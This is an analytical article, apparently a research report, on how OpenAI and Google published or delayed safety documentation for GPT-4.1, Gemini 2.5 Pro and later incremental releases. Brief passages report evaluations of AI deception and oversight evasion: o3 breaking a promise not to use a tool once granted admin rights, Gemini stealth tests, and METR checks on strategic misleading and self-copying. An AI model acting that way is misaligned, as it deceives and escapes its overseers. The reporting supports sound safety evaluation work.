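Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the AI industry's main tool for transparency and for describing safety tests. He acknowledged that each company can decide whether and when to publish one. TechCrunch added that, before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher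 risk.

Woodside's argument is stronger for GPT-4.1's improvements in coding than for those in speed and cost, which made up much of its progress. Gains in speed and cost let an attacker make more attempts for the same money but don't give the model new knowledge. Adler's argument applies even if the model is harmless, because without a system card the public has no account of how the company checked it.

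OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 just after the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework and said "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous". An anonymous former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is only one person's account, but it suggests that staff may have struggled to notice a missed test.

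### GPT-4.5 and Deep Research

OpenAI had used the same phrase seven weeks earlier about GPT-4.5, which it released on 27 February 2025. The first version of that model's system card contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". The Verge quoted the full passage, in which OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest language model but wrote that it introduced no new frontier capabilities. GPT-4.5 also performed below o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most of OpenAI's dangerous capability tests.

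OpenAI removed the sentence from the GPT-4.5 system card within hours of the release, according to an update to *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* confirms that the sentence was in the original card but not in the version linked in OpenAI's launch post.

In February, OpenAI published its conclusion that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" along with test results. The *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model in all four categories of risk that the company then tracked: "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "low" for cyberattacks and autonomy. In April, OpenAI gave the same phrase as its reason for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1.

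GPT-4.1 also replaced GPT-4.5 in the API. OpenAI announced that it would turn GPT-4.5 off on 14 July 2025 because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. Developers who switched moved from a model with a published dangerous capability assessment to one without.

OpenAI's safety reporting was already uneven before GPT-4.1, even for its stronger models. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI launched Deep Research earlier in 2025, weeks before publishing its system card. The label cannot explain that delay, because OpenAI's first card for GPT-4.5 showed Deep Research scoring higher than GPT-4.5 on most of the dangerous capability tests. OpenAI had also been criticized in December 2024 for publishing a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version of the model than the one it released.

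### Two frameworks in two days

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day after it launched GPT-4.1, so the Beta was still in force at the launch. OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, shortly afterwards, and says in their system card that this was the first launch under version 2.

The Beta had no exemption for models behind the frontier. It required OpenAI to catch any non-trivial change in capability, which seems to include a rise from 33% to 55% on a coding benchmark. OpenAI had also committed to deploying only models whose risk was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, so each model needed a risk rating before release. The Beta's procedures applied when risk increased in any one category, because capabilities in different domains "do not necessarily occur at the same rate", which is a good reason not to rely on a model's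 overall rank.

Coding ability affects one of those categories, model autonomy. Under the Beta, a model could reach "medium" autonomy if, with basic supporting software, it could carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small, self-contained repository. GPT-4.5 was rated "low" and scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.1 scored well above that, so there was reason to check whether it would also be rated "low". A "medium" rating would not have blocked the release, but OpenAI would have had to run the tests to find out whether the model had reached that level.

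OpenAI could reply that the Beta was meant to track the risk from its models as a whole. It had already assessed o1, o3-mini and Deep Research, so a model weaker than these in every category would not change the overall risk. This is a reasonable reading, since the Beta did not list which releases needed a separate assessment. But OpenAI would need to know that GPT-4.1 was weaker in every category, and a general ranking cannot establish that.

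The Preparedness Framework (Beta) did not require OpenAI to publish a system card for each model. It mentioned system cards only as an example of the company's existing safety processes. OpenAI could therefore withhold the card without breaching the framework, but skipping the evaluations would have been much harder to justify. Amdo commented only on the card, not on the evaluations.

If the label was accurate, it also took GPT-4.1 outside the promises made in Seoul, which OpenAI itself had described as concerning frontier models.

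In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced version 2 of the framework and promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models and discloses the results. Version 2 also covers updated deployments, so it could apply to GPT-4.1's release in ChatGPT in May if the model had a plausible chance of reaching a High capability threshold.

### The ChatGPT release and the Safety Evaluations Hub

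On 14 May 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini to all users, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI later scheduled both models for removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and left the API unchanged at that time, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision on X on the day of the ChatGPT release. TechCrunch reported that he argued GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities (types of input and output, such as images or sound) or ways of using a model, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He concluded that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models". This was a better defence than the one in April because Heidecke named a specific model for comparison and gave reasons that others could examine, though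 he cited no test results.

The same day, OpenAI opened a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covered four kinds of test:

- whether a model refuses requests for disallowed content, such as hateful material or illicit advice;
- whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training;
- how often it makes factual errors;
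- whether it follows the right instructions when those from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict.

eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported two of GPT-4.1's results, 0.40 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.63 on PersonQA, which has questions about people. Such results are useful to customers, but none of the four kinds of test measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

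A full system card contains much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted about 31 pages in the card for o3 and o4-mini, including 7 on ordinary safety tests, 16 on frontier risks and 5 on external evaluations. The Hub's tests overlap with the ordinary safety tests. OpenAI described the Hub's results as a subset and advised anyone who wanted a more complete view to read them alongside its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

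None of these public statements shows whether OpenAI ran dangerous capability tests on GPT-4.1. The launch post doesn't mention any, Amdo and Heidecke spoke only about the model's status, and the Hub is explicitly incomplete. OpenAI probably ran some, because it already had automated tests and had used its dangerous capability tests on GPT-4.5 less than two months earlier. But this is a guess, and OpenAI could easily have said whether it ran them.

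### Was GPT-4.1 weaker where it mattered?

Heidecke's comparison with o3 could support a stronger argument than the one he made. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had determined that o3 did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. If GPT-4.1 was no more capable than o3 in each of these categories, it was below High too. But Heidecke referred only to "intelligence" in general, which does not establish that GPT-4.1 was no more capable in every category.

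Outsiders could not make this comparison on the day GPT-4.1 launched, because OpenAI had not yet released o3. The strongest models in the launch post were o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. OpenAI published these scores for them, with the two reasoning models at their "high" setting:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in code repositories) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 49.3% | 38.0% |
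| Aider polyglot, "diff" format (editing code in several languages) | 52.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 44.9% |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs, by value) | 35.1% | 32.1% | 18.0% | 37.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 66.3% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 69.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% | 36.7% |
| OpenAI-MRCR, two needles, 128,000 tokens (finding the right passage in a long text) | 57.2% | 22.1% | 18.7% | 38.5% |

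GPT-4.1 was well behind OpenAI's reasoning models in science and mathematics. It led on SWE-bench Verified and on long texts, but it was not clearly OpenAI's best model for coding, since both reasoning models beat it on Aider polyglot and GPT-4.5 beat it on SWE-Lancer. OpenAI also seems to have overstated GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, giving it as 26.6 percentage points in the text of the post when the scores in the post's table are 16.6 points apart. GPT-4.1 also did not lead the industry in coding, as The Decoder noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly reached 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

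"Not a frontier model" fairly described GPT-4.1's overall rank, but rank alone doesn't show how far a model is from a danger threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI had not found any of its models to be at the High level, so GPT-4.1's lower rank was evidence of lower risk. The same argument is much weaker now that OpenAI has placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, because a model could be well behind Astra and still be dangerous.

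The evidence that GPT-4.1 was below High is fairly good for biology. GPT-4.1 scored lower on GPQA Diamond than the other three models, including GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had rated only "medium" for biological weapons. But GPQA tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, and doesn't measure how well a model can help someone fix laboratory work that has gone wrong.

The ranking is less informative about cyberattacks, because GPT-4.1's strengths were in working with code. The o3 card describes a test in which Pattern Labs, a security organization, gave o3 and the smaller o4-mini the same set of hacking challenges. Of the 13 medium challenges, o3 solved 7 and o4-mini solved 9. The smaller model also had a higher average success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 34% compared with 29%. With so few challenges, these differences could easily be chance, but they don't support the idea that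 the model with the higher overall rank is always better at hacking.

Still, neither model solved any of the four hard challenges, and Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's High threshold requires far more, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-4.1 would have had to be much better at hacking than o3 to reach that threshold.

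Of GPT-4.1's features, the million-token limit fits Heidecke's defence least well. It allows a model to read several large codebases at once, which could help someone searching for weaknesses, even though it isn't a new modality. But GPT-4.1 used very long texts poorly. On Graphwalks, a benchmark that requires a model to trace connections through a long list, its score on one task fell from 61.7% on texts below 128,000 tokens to 19.0% on longer ones.

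GPT-4.1 was therefore very probably below High in biology and cyberattacks, and nothing in its scores suggests that it was close to High in AI self-improvement. But this is an inference from benchmarks that mostly measure other abilities. A page of results from OpenAI's own automated tests would have been better evidence than the label.

### What outside testers found

Within weeks of the launch, people outside OpenAI reported problems with GPT-4.1's behaviour. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding faults because it sells this kind of testing. But according to the encyclopedia entry *GPT 4.1*, a separate team led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans also found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be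 more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more inclined to act against its developers' intentions.

A dangerous capability assessment would probably not have caught either problem, because OpenAI runs it on a version of the model that almost never refuses. Two models with the same knowledge would get about the same result, even if only one of them normally refused harmful requests.

The ordinary safety tests in a system card would have had a better chance of catching what SplxAI found. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI compared how often those models and o1 produced disallowed content in response to direct requests and under jailbreaks. If OpenAI had published the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in April, it could have warned developers before they switched. The tests might still have missed the problem, since a fixed set of known jailbreaks doesn't cover every way of misusing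 a model.

Some system cards also report tests for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined o3 before its release. In one test, o3 promised not to use a tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used it anyway when it was helpful. A card for GPT-4.1 might have included a similar study, but OpenAI had not committed to one for every release.

OpenAI has since treated a model's willingness to help with misuse as a matter of disallowed content. When Anthropic tested some of OpenAI's models and found room for improvement in this area, OpenAI replied that the findings broadly matched its own work on reducing hate speech and illicit advice, and that GPT-5 was significantly better. On that view, a model can be too willing to help with a scam and still be far from any threshold for severe harm, so the outside findings are compatible with OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1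 was not a frontier model. They better support Adler's complaint, because developers who built products on GPT-4.1 in its first month had no safety results from OpenAI to compare with SplxAI's.

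## Why did Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documentation come weeks after its release?

Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was only "experimental". The company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as its most capable model and said it had already tested the model for safety, but planned to publish the results later. It published a short model card 22 days after the launch and the first dangerous capability results 34 days after the launch.

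### From launch to technical report

Google released the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer from soon after the launch, reported that the launch post didn't mention safety. Within days, Google made the model available to all its free users, saying on X that it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

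On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release, and that a model card was "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are tests by staff outside the team that built the model, and Google uses them to decide on releases. Google had still not published the card a week later, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported the statement.

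On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". According to TIME's later summary of her account, Google uses such releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before its production launch. Google would publish a card at that launch, describing safety tests it had already run.

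Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, when it also began to call the model a "preview". The card had seven numbered pages and a cover, although press reports counted six or eight. On 28 April, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave dangerous capability results and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google updated the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. A longer technical report followed in late June, according to Nolan.

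### A reason based on stage

Google could not have used OpenAI's reason for GPT-4.1, that stronger models existed. In the April model card, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 80.2% for the best single-attempt score Google listed for a rival. It also led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, scoring 18.8% to o3-mini's 14.0%. It trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at fixing real code, but it was clearly a frontier model under the definition that companies had accepted in Seoul.

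Doshi's argument was about timing. She accepted that Google owed the public a model card, but she tied the duty to the production launch.

Such a delay is reasonable only for a release with few users that the developer can withdraw before it does harm. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own servers and could have switched it off. But according to TIME, hundreds of millions of free users had access. Many of them probably never tried the model, and Google placed some limits on its use, but the release was still far from the "limited" one that Doshi described. Thirty-four days is probably too short for a novice to build a biological weapon, but it is long enough for a cyberattack. An attacker would also keep any useful instructions after Google withdrew the model.

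The model also stayed the same when Google changed its label. In a footnote to the May card, Google said that the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April was Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, the version from 25 March. So Google hadn't spent those 22 days finishing a different model, and it could have published the April card at the launch if the tests and the writing were done by then.

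### What the model cards contained

The April card has almost nothing on dangerous capabilities. Google listed "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the kinds of testing it had done, but gave no results for them and promised a separate report "coming soon". The card's safety results came from automated tests of ordinary content rules. For instance, the model broke these rules 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro in text conversations.

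Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He said it lacked details such as the results of red-teaming for bioweapon instructions. He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full launch.

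Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family". He suggested this could leave out versions Google fine-tunes for fields such as cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

The version of 28 April met much of this criticism. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its update of 9 May, gives these results for the model that Google had launched in March:

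- In biology and in radiological and nuclear weapons, experts found its answers more detailed and accurate than those of earlier Gemini models. It did not consistently get a user past the steps that usually stop an attacker.
- In cyberattacks, it solved 10 of 13 medium challenges and 1 of 13 hard ones in Google's older set of tests. On a new and broader benchmark it solved 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges.
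- In AI research, it did worse on average than human experts, but its best attempts beat the reference solutions that people had written.
- In deceptive alignment, which here means the ability to get around human oversight, it passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation.

Google concluded that the model had not reached any "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. But the model had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the critical level as an early warning. A model reaches the critical level if it makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google thought a revision within the next few months might do so, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

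For more than a month, Google's published documents did not include this important information about a model already available to many people. The information doesn't show that the launch was unsafe. If Google's results are right, the model was still below the level at which Google would require stronger safeguards.

Some gaps remained in May. All the published biological and chemical results came from Google's own tests. Google did not have experts assess the model's open-ended answers on chemical weapons. It left chemistry to outside testers and did not publish their names or findings, so the public had only multiple-choice scores for chemical weapons.

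The AI research results also contain two figures that are hard to reconcile. In its summary, Google gives an average score of 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches a good human solution, but in the text it gives "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance". It had recalculated the first figure for the May update and may have forgotten to update the second. Readers could notice this small slip only because Google had published the results.

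### Did the dangerous capability tests come before the launch?

Unfinished testing is the more serious of Bankston's two explanations, because it would mean that Google released a new frontier model before it knew the model's dangerous capabilities. Google's documents do not rule this out. The spokesperson's statement on 2 April covered development and assurance evaluations, which the April card lists separately from the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations. In the card, Google described everything on the list as "held prior to release", but by then it was releasing the model for a second time, as a preview, so "release" may refer to the preview. Google dropped "prior to release" from the corresponding sentence in the May version.

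Google also explained in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it assumes no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Its procedure was to test at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, so on this reasoning Google could have followed the procedure and still launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without first testing it for dangerous capabilities. Such a launch would be much harder to defend now, because Google DeepMind's scope rule refers to the first external deployment of a new frontier model.

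None of this proves that the tests came late. Google may have finished them in March and spent a month writing them up, and an editor may have cut the three words for no particular reason. But Google told journalists only that it had tested the model before release, without specifying that these tests covered dangerous capabilities. It could settle the question by publishing the dates of its dangerous capability tests.

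### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK published their open letter to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories from Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

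The signatories argued that once anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". One of them, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to send feedback when the brakes fail. They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
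- name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, and say when they did their testing.

The letter is less fair about what Google had published by August. It mentions only a "minimal" card that appeared after a month, and omits the dangerous capability results in the longer version. But it correctly says that Google had given no substantive detail about external evaluations.

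In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK or US government had tested the model. In August, it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the Institute received the model only after its release on 25 March, so its findings could not have affected the decision to launch. TIME did not report when the others received it.

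Google DeepMind said it was keeping its public commitments. It told TIME that the Institute and other outside testers took part in safety checks on its models, including Gemini 2.5. This could be true even if the Institute tested the model only after release, but many readers would assume the testing came first. Google partly met the signatories' third demand by naming testers, but its statements did not define deployment or give a timetable.

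In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US watchdog with the power to screen the world's most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### Which promises did Google break?

Google had made relevant promises on three occasions. At the White House in July 2023, it promised to publish reports on all significant public releases "more powerful than the current industry frontier", including dangerous capability evaluations as far as it could responsibly disclose them. Google's own benchmark claims put Gemini 2.5 Pro above that frontier, so the promise covered it, and there was no exception for experimental releases. The 16 April model card did not meet the promise, but the 28 April version supplied most of what was missing. Because the promise set no deadline, Google was late in keeping it but did not clearly break it.

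The same is true of Google's promises to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, which it made in October 2023 under a voluntary G7 code and again in Seoul. The first model card covered these subjects, but in little detail. The delay still went against the purpose of all three promises, because the reports came too late to warn the first users.

A sensible argument against requiring every report on launch day is that staff might rush the tests or the writing to meet the date. A company could address this by promising a report within a month. Google made no such promise, and it published the dangerous capability results three days after that deadline would have passed.

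In Seoul, Google also promised to assess risks before deployment. Whether it kept this promise depends on when it ran the dangerous capability tests. The commitments ask companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate", which allowed Google to leave out the UK institute before the launch. But Google had shared earlier Gemini models with the institute, and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes what seems a fair argument that Google violated the spirit of this commitment.

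The letter's strongest case for a breach concerns Google's promise to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google did not answer when journalists asked about this, then published a model card that mentioned only unnamed testers. It took five months to confirm that a government had been involved. PauseAI considers this an explicit violation, which seems right. Google could reply that this promise has no deadline either, but that is a weak excuse for not answering a direct question.

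Some other developers took as long as Google or longer to publish safety reports. TIME noted that xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had no safety report for it in late August. OpenAI took 22 days to publish its report on Deep Research, the same time Google took to publish its first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Google's record since then

Google has been much faster since, at least where the dates are clear enough to check.

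| Model | First public access | Safety documentation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April; dangerous capability results on 28 April | 22 days; 34 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06) | 6 May 2025, going by the version name | Updated card on 9 May | 3 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card on 18 November; separate safety report in November | None; at most 12 days |
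| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Card in July, mentioned in the launch post | Apparently none |

Google put Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) online hours before the model's launch and then withdrew it, but someone had saved a copy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the fuller results. Google also said in its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that it was giving safety testers access to Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode, before offering it to subscribers.

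By July 2026, even Google's faster and cheaper Flash models needed serious precautions, and Google DeepMind launched Gemini 3.6 Flash with stronger safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A month's delay in documentation would matter more for such a model than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But documentation that is published promptly may not contain new test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the dangerous capability assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, because Flash is "less capable". The frontier safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* likewise begins with the evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

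The gap has also become harder to measure. Google put exact dates on its cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but since Gemini 3 Pro it has often given only the month. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated "February 2026", and its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is dated "August 2026". A card dated only by month could have come out on launch day or several weeks later.

This makes it hard to settle a dispute over Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Model Drop*, the newsletter writer handyai complained that Google had launched the model without a safety card. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is dated May 2026. The complaint may have been true on launch day and out of date soon afterwards, or the writer may have missed the card.

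Google published a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and one for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July. A broader remark from that July, that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable safety report, is therefore wrong if it means that Google had published no safety documentation. The planned flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was not yet available to the public, as The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported, so Google had no public release of it to report on.

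The remark is more convincing if "comparable" means as detailed as the report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page describes the company's safety reports as the place for full results and its model cards as summaries. The card for 3.5 Flash also lacks detail in places. For example, the web version of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the model's known limitations and acceptable uses.

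Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and restricted access at first. This is much closer to what Doshi described in 2025 than the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch was. If Google documents a restricted model before opening it to everyone, the public loses little by waiting for the report.

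## Can a new release rely on the assessment of an earlier or larger model?

After fully assessing one model, a developer often releases several closely related models, such as an updated version, a cheaper one, or one that spends longer on each answer. Repeating the whole assessment for each would usually teach the developer very little. But the earlier assessment is a good guide only if the new release is close to the assessed model in the respects that matter, which is hard to establish without rerunning some of the tests.

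### Small updates

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, is the main account of GPT-5's safety. GPT-5.1 followed three months later, and the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is only four pages long because it builds on the earlier card.

For the addendum, OpenAI repeated its ordinary safety tests. It measured how often the two versions of GPT-5.1 gave disallowed answers, how well they resisted known jailbreaks, and how they handled harmful requests that included images. It also reported on mental health and users' emotional dependence on the model, which the original card had not measured.

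OpenAI covered GPT-5.1's dangerous capabilities in one paragraph. It carried over its decision to treat GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, where GPT-5 had been below High, it evaluated near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the new models had no "plausible chance" of reaching High. It didn't name these evaluations or give their scores.

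OpenAI did much less than a full assessment, but it divided the work sensibly. Where it carried over a verdict that the model was dangerous, the safeguards stayed on, so the public would be worse off only if the update had jumped a further level, to Critical. It ran new tests in the two areas where the earlier model had been judged below the threshold, because a mistake there would have meant releasing a dangerous model without those safeguards.

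In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare for later versions that might be more capable. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but described the model as "on the cusp" of that ability.

The addendum is weaker evidence for outsiders. "No plausible chance" is the wording of OpenAI's own scope rule, so the company clearly tested before deciding, which its framework doesn't strictly require. But without scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.1 was far below High or just under it, or how much more capable GPT-5.2 could be before reaching High.

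OpenAI did publish scores for the ordinary safety tests, and they show how much a small update can change. Each figure below is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 |
| Illicit advice involving violence | 0.954 | 0.934 |
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 |
| Self-harm requests with images | 0.976 | 0.936 |
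| Known jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.967 |

OpenAI built most of these tests from conversations its models had handled badly, so the scores exaggerate how often the models fail in normal use. Some scores rose and others fell. The changes were even larger for the Instant models, whose resistance to known jailbreaks rose from 0.683 for the 15 August version of GPT-5 to 0.850 for the 3 October version and 0.976 for GPT-5.1. An update that adds no dangerous knowledge can therefore make a model considerably easier or harder to misuse.

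### Stating the margin in advance

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, addressed future updates more explicitly. It spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's main reasoning model. According to OpenAI, METR thought the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate beyond human control. METR added that these conclusions would probably hold after further development, as long as the next improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

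METR measured that improvement as a change in time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. The time horizon rose from about 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. By stating the margin in advance, METR gave OpenAI a way to tell when the old conclusions would no longer apply. But the measurement is rough, with a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 of 65 minutes to four and a half hours, so a modest update could use up the margin without anyone noticing.

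METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, for instance that the company had not trained GPT-5 in a way that would encourage the model to hide relevant information. That might not be true of a successor with the same time horizon if OpenAI trained it differently. And the margin applied only to the three risks METR had examined, which did not include biological weapons. OpenAI didn't refer to METR's margin when it released GPT-5.1.

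Anthropic faced a similar decision in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 about eleven weeks after Claude Opus 4. Its policy then still had the fourfold trigger and the six-month rule. In a system card addendum, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy required no new dangerous capability tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to track progress in capabilities and check its assumptions, and published the results. It released the model with the same level of safeguards as Claude Opus 4.

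This is probably the best way to treat a small update. Anthropic explained why its rule did not apply, then tested whether that was the right outcome. This was more useful to readers than OpenAI's paragraph on GPT-5.1 because they could see results. But the testing was voluntary, and a company in more of a hurry could have skipped it without breaking the same policy.

OpenAI has since done more for at least some small updates. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, a month after the original launch, it published another system card. OpenAI assessed the new versions' capabilities instead of relying on the July assessment, treated them as High for both cyberattacks and biology, and kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards on that basis. It distinguished the new versions from the July ones by month, because the July versions stayed in use in some products under the same names.

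Evidence from November 2026 shows that a small change in version number doesn't justify relying on an earlier assessment. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released externally to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than twelve weeks earlier, and a developer that carried over its assessment would have missed that the new model had reached the threshold. OpenAI also observed that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

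### Which earlier model is the comparator?

How large an update looks depends on which model the developer compares it with, as with Anthropic's old fourfold trigger. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into an index of general capability. The table below uses its scores for the OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, that scored higher than all of the company's earlier models. Suppose that a model needs a full assessment if it scores at least 4 points more than the model it is compared with, and that GPT-5 has already had a full assessment.

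| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 0.9 | **4.7** |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 2.7 | **6.6** |

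No model reaches the 4-point trigger when compared with its immediate predecessor, although the total gain is 11.3 points. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro both reach it when compared with the last fully assessed model. The trigger is hypothetical, and the table doesn't show that OpenAI left any of these models unassessed.

If a gain of T points over the previous model triggers a full assessment, a developer can make *k* releases and gain almost *k* × T points without one. If the gain is measured from the last fully assessed model instead, an exempt model is always less than T points ahead of that model. Developers who compare each model with the one before may be acting in good faith, since every step is small.

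Even with the better comparator, GPT-5.2 misses the trigger by only 0.2 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.1, and the index is unlikely to be accurate enough to support such fine distinctions. If Pro models don't count as separate releases, the first model to reach the trigger is instead GPT-5.3 Codex, which is 5.9 points above GPT-5. GPT-5.5 then falls short because it is only 2.7 points above GPT-5.3 Codex.

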